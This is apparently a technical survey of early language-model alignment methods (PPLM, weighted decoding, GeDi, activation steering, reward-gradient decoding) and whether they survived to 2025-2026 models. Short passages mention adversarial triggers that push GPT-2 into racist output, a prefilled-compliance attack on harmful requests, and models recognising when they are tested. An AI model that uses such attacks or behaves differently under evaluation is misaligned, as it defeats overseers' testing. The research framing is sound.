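# Which early language model alignment techniques survived scaling and which did not

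## What the early techniques tried to do, and what counts as survival

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. An alignment technique is a method for making the model produce the text people want, which often differs from what it would produce by default. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers proposed many of these techniques and tried most of them on models that are small by present standards, with roughly 0.1 to 2 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, adjusted during training). Some of the ideas later shaped the large commercial models of 2025 and 2026, while others now appear only in research papers.

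### How a language model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2, the model used in many of the early experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this about a hundred times to produce a paragraph.

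The probability of a whole reply follows by multiplication. If the model gives "Good" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, and then gives "morning" 0.2 as the second, the reply "Good morning" has probability 0.1. For a text $x$ made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A program that only picks the next token also defines a probability for every complete text, and most of the mathematics of alignment techniques deals with complete texts.

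Training uses the same prediction task. The training program feeds the model a passage of existing text, checks how much probability the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over an enormous collection of text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only on this task. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the model as trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. A model trained this way, but not yet trained to follow instructions or preferences, is called a base model.

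### Why base models produced toxic and off-task text

That training task does not depend on what a reader wants. A base model given a question may answer it, but it may just as well continue with more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. The task also does not favor true text over false text. The GPT-2 page on Hugging Face, a site that distributes models, repeats OpenAI's warning that such models "do not distinguish fact from fiction". Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, states more generally that unless every training text is an example of what people want from an assistant, a model that imitates the texts well will sometimes do what people do not want. Korbak's list of failures includes insults and threats, private details copied word for word from the training data, and invented facts with invented sources.

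Toxicity was easier to measure than most of these because an automatic scorer already existed. Perspective API is a commercial attribute classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text has some property, in this case that it is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each in half, and had GPT-2 continue the first half 25 times, for up to 20 tokens each time. The chance that at least one of the 25 continuations scored as toxic was 0.48 when the first half was harmless and 0.88 when it was toxic. The lower figure is less dramatic than it looks. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, a rate of about 2.6% per continuation would produce it, though that is still a high rate for a product that answers millions of requests.

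The training text was a clear source of the problem. Gehman and colleagues ran the same classifier over GPT-2's training text and found that 4.3% of the documents scored as toxic. Reddit users had shared at least 63,000 of the documents in communities that Reddit banned or quarantined. A larger model did not help. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the version of GPT-2 in the main comparison, but its figure for harmless prompts was 0.50, compared with GPT-2's 0.48. When the researchers tried the simple fix of preventing GPT-2 from producing any word on a list of slurs and swearwords, its figure fell only to 0.43.

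The classifier's errors carry over into these numbers. Classifiers of this kind overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities and in African American English. On a sample of 100 GPT-2 outputs, the researchers' own judgments agreed with Perspective API only 80% of the time. The scores are more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how offensive a reader would find the text.

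### What "alignment" meant from 2019 to 2022

Many early researchers wrote of "controlled" generation rather than "alignment", and they wanted to control fairly simple things. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced PPLM, a method for pushing GPT-2 towards a topic such as science or politics, towards positive or negative sentiment, and away from toxic text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way, and to summarise articles.

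By 2022 the goal had become more ambitious. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) takes the aim to be models that are "honest, helpful and harmless", a phrase that was common by then. A list of words is enough to define a topic, and a small classifier can recognise positive sentiment without seeing the user's request. Helpfulness depends on the request, so a scorer has to judge the answer in relation to it, and the most direct way to build such a scorer is to collect judgments from people. A technique that controlled topic or sentiment well could therefore be of little use for the new goal.

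Even the later goal was narrower than "alignment" in discussions of advanced AI, where people also worry about what a system would do if it pursued its own aims. Most of the work here involved stating what the designers wanted in a form that a computer could optimise, then getting a text generator to comply.

### The distribution most techniques aim at

Underneath the variety lies one formula. Write $\pi_0(x)$ for the probability that the base model gives to a reply $x$, and $r(x)$ for its reward, a number that is higher for better replies. The wanted distribution is

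$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts: the smaller it is, the further the result moves from the base model.

Suppose a model can give only three replies to a prompt. The first is the most typical of its training data but the least useful, and the third is rare but good.

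| Reply | Base probability | Reward | Wanted probability, β = 1 | Wanted probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β at 1, the exponential multiplies the three base probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.6, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 2.15, yields the fourth column. The third reply is the best but does not get the highest probability, because the base model gave it a low one. Halving β squares the multipliers, which raises the third reply's probability to two thirds.

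PPLM uses the same formula, with the reward set to $\log p(a \mid x)$ and β set to 1. Dathathri and colleagues start from Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a text given that it has attribute $a$ is proportional to $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$, the base model's probability times a classifier's. The two formulas match because the exponential undoes the logarithm. If a classifier gives the three replies probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of being polite, the products are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.09, and dividing by their sum gives the wanted probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

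Reinforcement learning arrives at the formula from another direction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training program adjusts the model's weights to raise the average score from a reward model, which has itself learned from human judgments. Left at that, the training has an ugly optimum. The best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring reply and repeats it forever. As Korbak and colleagues point out, this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from its starting point, and the charge is β times the KL divergence:

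$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

To calculate the divergence, we draw replies from the new model, work out how many times more probable each has become than it was under the base model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is measured in nats and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the table, the divergence from the base model is 0.30 nats for the β = 1 column and 1.06 for the β = 0.5 column. A model that always gave the third reply would have a divergence of 2.30, the logarithm of ten, because that reply's probability would have risen from 0.1 to 1. By comparison, Ziegler and colleagues let their models drift 6 to 10 nats in the story experiments.

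That the penalised training aims at $\pi^*$ takes a few lines to prove. The training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_0)$$

where the first term is the average reward of replies drawn from $\pi$. Taking logarithms in the formula for the wanted distribution and rearranging gives $r(x) = \beta \log \pi^*(x) - \beta \log \pi_0(x) + \beta \log Z$. Put this in place of the reward, and the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel:

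$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the model under training. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero exactly when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. In the toy example with β at 1, leaving the base model alone scores 0.5. Always giving the third reply has a reward of 2 but a penalty of 2.30, for a score of −0.30. The wanted distribution has an average reward of 1.064 and a penalty of 0.297, for a score of about 0.77, which is the logarithm of 2.15 and the highest score possible.

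Ziegler and colleagues had already given the form of this optimum in 2019. Korbak and colleagues added a derivation from Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. Their appendix sets β to 1 and assumes that rewards are never positive, so that the exponential of a reward can serve as a probability. The second assumption is only a minor restriction when rewards have an upper limit, because subtracting the same number from every reward leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged.

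The derivation also shows two ways a technique can fail. The target can be wrong because the reward does not measure what people care about. Or the target can be right, but the method may not reach it, or may need more resources than anyone will commit. One technique can therefore survive while another with the same target fails.

### Where the techniques act

The early techniques differ most plainly in the point at which they intervene, and the toy example can follow them along the way.

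A developer can intervene earliest in the training text, by deleting toxic documents or labeling them as toxic before the model sees them. Deleting every text that fails a yes-or-no test resembles using the formula with a reward of zero for text that passes and minus infinity for text that fails, because failing texts drop to probability zero and the rest keep their relative proportions. The resemblance is imperfect, since a model can produce a kind of sentence that its training text never contained. A second group of techniques, including RLHF, changes the weights of an existing model until it gives the three replies probabilities of something like 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. This takes a lot of computation once, but generating each reply afterwards takes no more computation than before.

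Prompting does not change the model's weights. Whoever runs the model places instructions or a sample conversation before the user's words, and the model continues the combined text. No one specifies a reward, so the formula applies only loosely. The prompt is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing, and replies that suit such a document become more probable.

Decoding-time methods also leave the weights unchanged, and many of them intervene at every token. For example, weighted decoding multiplies each next token's probability by a score for the wanted property. But the reward is defined for a finished reply, and the method has to act on an unfinished one. Suppose the first and second replies in the table begin with the same word and the third begins with another. The shared word has probability 0.9 under the base model and should have 0.66 under the wanted distribution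 with β at 1. Computing that second number requires knowing, after one word, how well the possible endings will score. PPLM and its relatives use a classifier to estimate this.

The last point is the finished answer, where nothing is left to guess. A program can let the base model write complete replies and accept the third kind always, the second with probability 0.37 and the first with probability 0.14. The accepted replies are then distributed exactly as in the β = 1 column. The model writes about 3.4 replies for each one the program keeps, or about 6.6 when β is 0.5. Best-of-n is a simpler, related procedure that samples a fixed number of answers and keeps the one a scorer rates highest.

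Gehman and colleagues distinguished methods that train the model further on chosen data from methods that only change decoding. They expected more practitioners to be able to use the decoding methods, which need no further training. That was sensible in 2020, when a researcher might want a few thousand samples from a small model. For a company with a billion users, further training is cheaper, because the company pays for a training run once but pays for extra computation on every token for as long as the model is in service.

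### Three verdicts, and how far to trust them

A technique *survived* if documents show that it was used to train or run widely used models in 2025 or 2026. It *survived in changed form* if its central idea or one of its components was used this way, but for a different job or at a different stage. For example, an attribute classifier that once steered every token and now only checks finished answers would count. A technique *did not survive* if no documents show either kind of use, even if researchers still publish on it.

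The verdicts are about whether a technique is still used, not how good it is. A technique may last because it requires few resources, and a model trained with a long-lived method may still have serious faults.

They also depend on what companies choose to publish, which is little. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. Several bear directly on alignment techniques, such as whether a company discloses every stage of a model's training, the objective of each stage, and the measures it took after pretraining to reduce risks. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before, though part of the drop may come from new and stricter indicators. IBM scored 95, while a middle group that includes Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek averaged 36. According to the project's own summary,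 Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Companies that release their models' weights may still disclose little else; DeepSeek and Alibaba both release theirs, and they scored 32 and 26.

The total score is a rough guide here, since it also covers matters such as water use and whistleblower policies. The companies' own documents show the gap more directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages, but its section on training data and process describes everything after pretraining in one sentence, as "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" towards the values in the company's published constitution for its models. A separate passage mentions that paid workers help with "preference selection",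 so human comparisons probably still play some part, but it doesn't specify which method uses them. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes in general terms the safety classifiers that help keep harmful material out of the training data and the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits part of the model's greater resistance to misuse to "new robustness safety training techniques", which could describe a descendant of nearly any method from 2019 to 2022.

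It is therefore easier to show that a technique is in use than that it was dropped. When a developer names a technique in a published recipe, we know the developer used it, but not how much it contributed. When no recipe mentions a technique, that is only weak evidence that it was dropped, and how weak depends on the technique. A method that acts on the training text or the weights may leave no trace that an outsider could recognise in the finished model. A method that acts on every token, such as a steering classifier, is harder to hide in a model with downloadable weights, because people run such models with their own software and a developer who relied on the classifier would have to release it too. Its absence from those releases is some evidence that it isn't used in those models. A commercial service could be running the same method behind a closed interface without anyone outside the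 company knowing, so for closed models "did not survive" can only mean that no public document shows the technique in use.

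## Steering a model with a classifier's gradients

Dathathri and colleagues developed the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) at Uber AI and released it in December 2019. PPLM is designed to sample text in proportion to the product of the base model's probability and a classifier's. Nobody can compute that product for every possible text, so PPLM approximates it by changing the model's activations before each token in the direction that raises the classifier's score fastest.

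### How PPLM picks each token

GPT-2 is a transformer, like nearly all later language models. Each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token processed. The key determines how heavily that token counts when the model processes later ones, and the value holds the information passed along. Earlier text affects the next token only through these stored lists, so editing them can change what comes next without changing the model's weights.

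The edits are chosen to raise a score, which Dathathri and colleagues computed with two kinds of attribute model. For topics, they used a list of words. The science list includes "atom", "fossil" and "telescope", and the score is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words as the next token. For sentiment and toxicity, they trained a single-layer classifier that takes as input the average of GPT-2's final-layer outputs over the text so far. Such a classifier has about 100,000 times fewer parameters than the language model.

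For each new token, the program goes through these steps:

1. It runs the language model on the text so far and scores the result with the attribute model.
2. It works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the keys and values would raise the score most.
3. It moves the keys and values a short way in that direction, then repeats the first two steps. Word lists take 3 such updates per token and the sentiment classifier takes 10.
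4. It runs the model once more with the edited keys and values, which gives new probabilities for the next token.
5. It mixes these with the unmodified model's probabilities and draws a token.

If $H$ stands for the stored keys and values and $\Delta H$ for the total change so far, each update is

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert^{\gamma}}, \qquad g = \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)$$

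The step size $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Dividing the gradient by a power of its length keeps a steep gradient from producing a very large step.

Left unchecked, these updates would find word sequences that please the classifier and make no sense. PPLM has two safeguards. The first is a KL penalty inside each update, which applies to the next-token distribution. The second is the mixing in step 5, where the program draws from

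$$p_{\text{final}} \propto \tilde{p}^{\,\gamma_{gm}}\; p^{\,1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

with $\tilde{p}$ for the edited probabilities, $p$ for the original ones and $\gamma_{gm}$ between 0.8 and 0.95. Take a token with an edited probability of 0.2 and set $\gamma_{gm}$ to 0.9. If its original probability was 0.01, its weight before normalisation is 0.15. If its original probability was one in a million, the weight falls to 0.06. The mixing penalises tokens that were wildly improbable to begin with, but fairly gently.

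The classifier also has to judge text that doesn't exist yet. PPLM looks one token ahead by feeding the model a weighted average of all tokens, an input that never occurs in real text. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting estimate is biased, but it takes little compute and can be differentiated.

The results were sensitive to the strength setting. With the prefix "The potato" and the science list, a step size of 0.04 produced readable but scientifically nonsensical prose. At 0.05, the text collapsed into repetitions of the word "experiment". Stopping the updates after 20 tokens prevented some of these collapses.

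### What the tests on GPT-2 found

The experiments used the 345-million-parameter GPT-2. For topics, the researchers combined seven word lists with 20 opening phrases, such as "In summary" and "The issue focused on". For sentiment, they used 15 openings, including "The chicken" and "The year is 1910." Three human judges compared each pair of samples and could mark one, both or neither as having the attribute. They also rated fluency from 1 to 5.

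The full system also generated ten samples at a time, discarded repetitive ones, and kept those that the attribute model scored highest. It kept three out of ten for topics and one out of ten for sentiment. The researchers tested this step, a form of best-of-n, separately from the gradients.

| Version | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
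| Ranking ten samples, no gradients | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradients, one sample | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradients and ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

The gradients produced nearly all of the topic control. GPT-2 seldom writes about the military after "In summary", so ten samples rarely include one on that topic. The gradients also raised the probability of related words that weren't on the list, which suggests that they did more than make a few words more frequent. Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with weighted decoding, which boosts the listed words' probabilities directly. Judges found 35.7% of the weighted decoding samples on topic, against 47.8% for PPLM in the same comparison. Results varied a lot by topic, from 27.2% for the military to 69.4% for politics.

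For sentiment, by contrast, GPT-2 writes gloomy sentences often enough without steering that ranking ten samples worked slightly better than the gradients, and the text was much more fluent. Only the two methods combined reached 73.7%. A good deal of PPLM's headline results therefore came from best-of-n, a far simpler technique.

PPLM's most striking result was on toxicity, where it took only one sample, so ranking played no part. Other researchers had published a way to find adversarial triggers, strings of text optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist output. Volunteers labelled 63.6% of GPT-2's continuations of nine such triggers as toxic, compared with 4.6% when PPLM followed the gradient away from toxicity. The evidence was weaker on ordinary prompts. When the prompt was just the name of an ethnic or religious group, toxicity fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another,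 but rose from 8% to 10% for a third. The triggers had also been optimised against plain GPT-2, and the experiment did not test whether an attacker who knew about the steering could optimise new ones against the combined system.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Dathathri and colleagues also compared PPLM with a GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning to write positive text. Human judges rated 84.4% of PPLM's samples as positive, compared with 13.3% of the trained model's. The result is surprising in hindsight, since reinforcement learning from human feedback became standard for building language models and PPLM did not.

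The test used only 15 openings with three samples each, or 45 pairs, so the two percentages correspond to 38 and 6 samples. A more detailed table in the paper's supplement lists the trained model at 26.7%, which would be 12 samples, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

PPLM also generated ten candidates for each sample and kept the one its own sentiment classifier ranked highest, whereas the trained model's samples were not selected this way. In the separate test of PPLM's components, gradients without ranking produced positive text 41.5% of the time. That is still well above either figure for the trained model, but the judges in that test were comparing different pairs, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.

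The test may also have suited the trained model poorly. Ziegler and colleagues had taught it to continue stories, and most of the test openings ("The potato", "The president of the country") don't read like the middle of a story. Its output had a perplexity of 217, against about 42 for plain GPT-2. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. The judges rated its fluency only a little below PPLM's, at 3.31 against 3.68, so the text was odd but not gibberish.

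An outside classifier, trained on a different set of movie reviews, scored the two systems almost the same, with 78.8% for PPLM and 77.8% for the trained model. This doesn't establish a tie either, because the PPLM figure averages positive and negative targets, while the trained model had only positive targets. Averaged over both targets, a system whose output doesn't depend on the target scores about 50% even if the classifier is biased, and plain GPT-2 scored 52.2%. On positive targets alone, a classifier that tends to label ordinary text positive could give a high score to a model that had learned nothing. Without plain GPT-2's score on positive targets, we can't tell whether 77.8% reflects strong control or almost none.

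The comparison shows only that, on short, odd openings, PPLM with ranking produced more recognisably positive text than one early model trained for something else. It doesn't show which method was better in general, or which would improve more with larger models and more human judgments.

### What the gradients cost

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) measured PPLM's speed on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with ten updates per token. It compared PPLM with the plain model and with the paper's own method, also called GeDi, in which a smaller model reweights the candidates for the next token. The last column converts the timings to a reply of 256 tokens, roughly a long paragraph.

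| System | Seconds per token | Time for 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL alone | 0.060 | 15 seconds |
| GPT-2 XL with GeDi | 0.095 | 24 seconds |
| GPT-2 XL with PPLM | 3.116 | 13 minutes |

PPLM was 52 times slower than the model it steered, mostly because of its design. Each update needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, and a backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass. Ten updates and a final forward pass therefore take at least 31 times the normal computation. Ranking ten samples multiplies the computation by ten, although a graphics processor can generate the samples in parallel.

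Faster hardware shortens the 13 minutes, but it also speeds up the unsteered model, so the ratio of their running times stays roughly the same. The tiny classifier adds little computation, but its gradients have to be backpropagated through the language model, so the total computation grows with the language model's size.

### From gradients to fixed vectors

One way to avoid the cost is to compute the direction once and reuse it. Activation steering does this. While the model runs, a program adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector $v$, to the activations $h$ (the intermediate numbers that a layer passes on):

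$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The simplest way to compute $v$ is to average the activations separately over texts that show a trait and texts that don't, then subtract one average from the other. This method needs no backward pass, and one addition per layer takes almost no compute.

Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations is closely related to PPLM. If a one-layer classifier reads the activations at the layer being edited, the gradient of its score points along the classifier's weights for any text, so it doesn't need to be recomputed at each token. PPLM needed a backward pass because its classifier read the end of the network, but its edits were spread throughout the network.

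Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, apply the recipe to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the process needs only a plain-language description of the trait to start. Software produces contrasting examples, and the difference in average activations becomes the vector. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the trait, which could undo personality changes that further training accidentally introduced. Developers can also monitor the model by measuring how far its activations lie along the vector, without changing them.

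Needing little compute made steering vectors practical for large models, but it did not make them the best tool. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with prompting and fine-tuning on Google's Gemma 2 models. The task was to work a given concept into answers to unrelated requests. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency, and the benchmark took the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. This scoring is harsh but sensible, because a steering method can fail by pushing too weakly or by ruining the answer.

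Prompting scored 0.894 at steering, fine-tuning methods scored between 0.615 and 0.741, and the difference-of-averages vector scored only 0.239. The method closest to PPLM in the comparison, which used a one-layer classifier's weights as the vector, scored 0.098. The same kind of classifier scored 0.940 at detecting whether a concept was present, where guessing would score 0.5. A direction that separates two kinds of text very well may therefore do little when used to steer the model. This gap helps explain why one-layer classifiers were later used as monitors.

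Part of the result may come from poor choices of vector. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited the benchmark's sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large dictionary of candidate directions. They selected and labelled directions using human-tagged posts from Stack Exchange and tuned the strength of each one. This brought steering close to the benchmark's reference score for fine-tuning, but prompting still scored higher. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest the comparison is a little unfair to steering, since developers train these models specifically to follow instructions.

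That is a fair complaint about the benchmark, but it is also what matters most when choosing a method. In 2019, asking GPT-2 for a cheerful paragraph about potatoes did not reliably produce one, so PPLM met a need. Once developers had trained models to follow requests, a sentence in the prompt could do the same thing without a classifier or its gradients.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in a broader comparison. It tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, measuring both their success and their side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety. No activation-steering method made a model express the target concept more strongly than prompting did without also doing more damage. Stronger steering generally brought larger side effects. Vectors still have the advantage of adjustable strength, and some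 reached levels of control that prompting did not.

Other work suggests why the damage is hard to avoid. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports widespread side effects across 67 behaviors in three models. The effects were often lopsided, so that steering towards one behavior might strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first, but they were at least fairly predictable. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and found pairs of vectors whose sum steered towards a task unrelated to either. These results suggest that a vector's label is a poor guide to what it will do at a new strength or when combined with other vectors.

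Larger models may be harder to steer. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small experiment in which the range of steering strengths that worked narrowed as the models grew. The experiment steered models against well-known facts, which may be unusually hard, so it is only weak evidence of a general trend.

One refinement, activation capping, raises activations along a direction only when they fall below a set minimum. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies it to a direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from other characters it can play. The researchers set the minimum at the 25th percentile of values from 912,000 sampled answers, and had to apply it at several layers at once to get a useful effect. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), minimums set on English text do not carry over to other languages.

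### Gradients from a reward model

Gradient guidance itself has also come back. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) take the gradient from a reward model instead of a classifier, so their method, GGRO, can target helpfulness as well as topic or sentiment.

Reward models' gradients are noisy. An earlier method, SEA, used these gradients to adjust the logits directly and often produced incoherent text, which the base model then had to rewrite. In Lin and Zhang's tests, SEA's answers scored 7.34 for helpfulness, while the same model scored 8.03 without steering.

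GGRO uses the gradient much more sparingly than PPLM, which edited the activations at nearly every token. It lets the model write normally until the entropy of the next-token probabilities exceeds 1.5 nats, which is about as uncertain as an even choice among four or five tokens. At that point, GGRO uses the gradient to choose a single token to insert into the text, without editing the activations, and the model continues from there to the next uncertain point. GGRO generates up to eight versions of each such segment and keeps the one with the highest reward. With this threshold, inserted tokens made up about 10% of the text.

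Lin and Zhang tested GGRO mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. One test paired harmful requests with a reply that already began "Sure, I can help with that." The unsteered model then produced harmful content 54.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for best-of-64 and 26.2% for GGRO. Elsewhere GGRO did only slightly better than best-of-64, scoring 8.75 against 8.67 for helpfulness and 54.0% against 52.5% on a set of difficult exam questions. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, harmful replies fell only from 67.8% to 59.4%.

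When Lin and Zhang removed the gradients and kept the segment-by-segment selection, the rate of harmful replies rose from 26% to 38%, so the gradients helped reduce harmful replies. Accuracy on the exam questions fell by 1.1 percentage points, which is two or three answers out of 210. As with PPLM's sentiment results, much of the benefit comes from ranking several attempts.

Steering with gradients is faster than it used to be but still slow. GGRO took 252 minutes to produce 100 short replies, or about two and a half minutes each, while best-of-64 took 201 minutes. On the longer exam answers, GGRO was more than three times as fast as best-of-64. Both methods are slow, though the timings do not include the unsteered model for comparison. Yang and colleagues also tested ODESteer, a 2026 method that follows the gradient of a learned function through the activations in several small steps, which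 is closer to PPLM's design. It was one of the methods that did not beat prompting at balancing control against side effects.

### Verdict

PPLM did not survive. No public document shows a developer using a classifier's gradients to steer each token in a widely used model in 2025 or 2026, and GGRO and ODESteer remain research methods. The extra computation alone would have ruled PPLM out for a large service, and instruction-following models then removed most of the reason to use it.

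The case is less clear for fixed steering vectors, because a developer can build one into the weights, where nobody would see it. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) describes a recent example in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small Qwen model to improve its mathematics. The edit was equivalent to pushing the activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depended on the text.

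The documented use of steering vectors at a leading company is in testing. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behavior in a test less reassuring. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses how Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along directions related to evaluation before its release. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, reports that the company "inhibited internal vector representations related to evaluation awareness" and measured the effect on the model's behavior. Steering vectors are useful for testing how a model would behave if one thing inside it were different, but they do not count as survivors either, because testing is neither training a model nor running it for users.

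## Reweighting each next token with a smaller model

PPLM was slow because its gradients had to pass through the large language model. In weighted decoding, the large model runs once per token as usual, and a second model, usually much smaller, produces scores that adjust the output probabilities without changing anything inside the large model. Researchers published several versions between 2020 and 2023, which differ mainly in how the second model computes its scores.

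### How weighted decoding works

Suppose a model has written "The waiter was" and the goal is a positive restaurant review. For simplicity, suppose only three tokens can come next. A classifier scores each one by the probability that the finished review will be positive.

| Next token | Model's probability | Score | Result at weight 1 | Result at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rude | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
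| quick | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| charming | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

At weight 1, the program multiplies each probability by its score, which gives 0.05, 0.18 and 0.18, and divides by their sum, 0.41. At weight 2 it squares the scores first, so the products become 0.005, 0.108 and 0.162. In general, for a wanted property $a$ and a weight $\omega$:

$$p_\omega(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) \;\propto\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; p(a \mid x_{\le t})^{\omega}$$

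With a weight of 1 and perfect scores, this procedure would sample exactly from $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)/p(a)$, which was also PPLM's target distribution. Bayes' rule multiplies each token's probability by $p(a \mid x_{\le t}) / p(a \mid x_{<t})$, the factor by which the new token changes the chance of success. When these factors are multiplied over a whole text, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving $p(a \mid x)/p(a)$ times the text's original probability $p(x)$.

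Perfect scores can't be computed in practice, though, because they depend on how the text will end. A review that begins "The waiter was quick" may continue "and friendly" or "to blame the kitchen". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible endings of 20 tokens, and an exact calculation would have to cover all of them for each candidate token.

The crudest version of weighted decoding adds a fixed amount to the logits of words on a list, without considering how the text will continue. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, tested it on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 with PPLM's topics and opening phrases. To check whether the text was about the topic, they counted related words that were not on the list. Samples contained an average of 0.14 such words, fewer than the 0.22 in GPT-2's ordinary output, because the steered model often repeated the listed words. Human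 judges marked 49% of the samples as on topic but rated their fluency at only 2.50 out of 5.

### Scoring a text before it is finished

GeDi gets its scores from a small language model instead of an ordinary classifier. Krause and colleagues fine-tuned the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on texts that began with a label, such as "positive" or "negative", so that it could predict text of either kind. At each step, GeDi runs this model twice on the text so far, once with the wanted label and once with the opposite label $\bar a$. If the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into a score:

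$$p(a \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{p(x_{\le t} \mid a)}{p(x_{\le t} \mid a) + p(x_{\le t} \mid \bar a)}$$

For example, an opening word with probability 0.04 under the positive label and 0.01 under the negative one gets a score of 0.8. Each run of a language model produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so two runs, one under each label, are enough to score all the candidates. An ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each candidate.

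In principle, the formula also accounts for how the text might continue, because the probability of a beginning is the total probability of all the texts that start that way. But those probabilities come from the small model, and the large model might continue the text differently. Krause and colleagues also departed from the exact formula in practice. They scaled the log-probabilities by the length of the text, used a weight above 1, and removed low-scoring tokens.

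Contrasting the two labels also helps keep the subject of the guide's training data out of the generated text. Words like "cinematic" are common in both positive and negative film reviews, so they cancel out of the score. Krause and colleagues trained one guide on film reviews and gave it the openings of book chapters. Judges thought that more than half of the samples resembled film reviews when the guide wrote positive text itself, but only 2% did when it steered the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, steering lowered the average toxicity rating from 1.45 to between 1.13 and 1.17 on a scale of 1 to 3, with no loss in rated quality.

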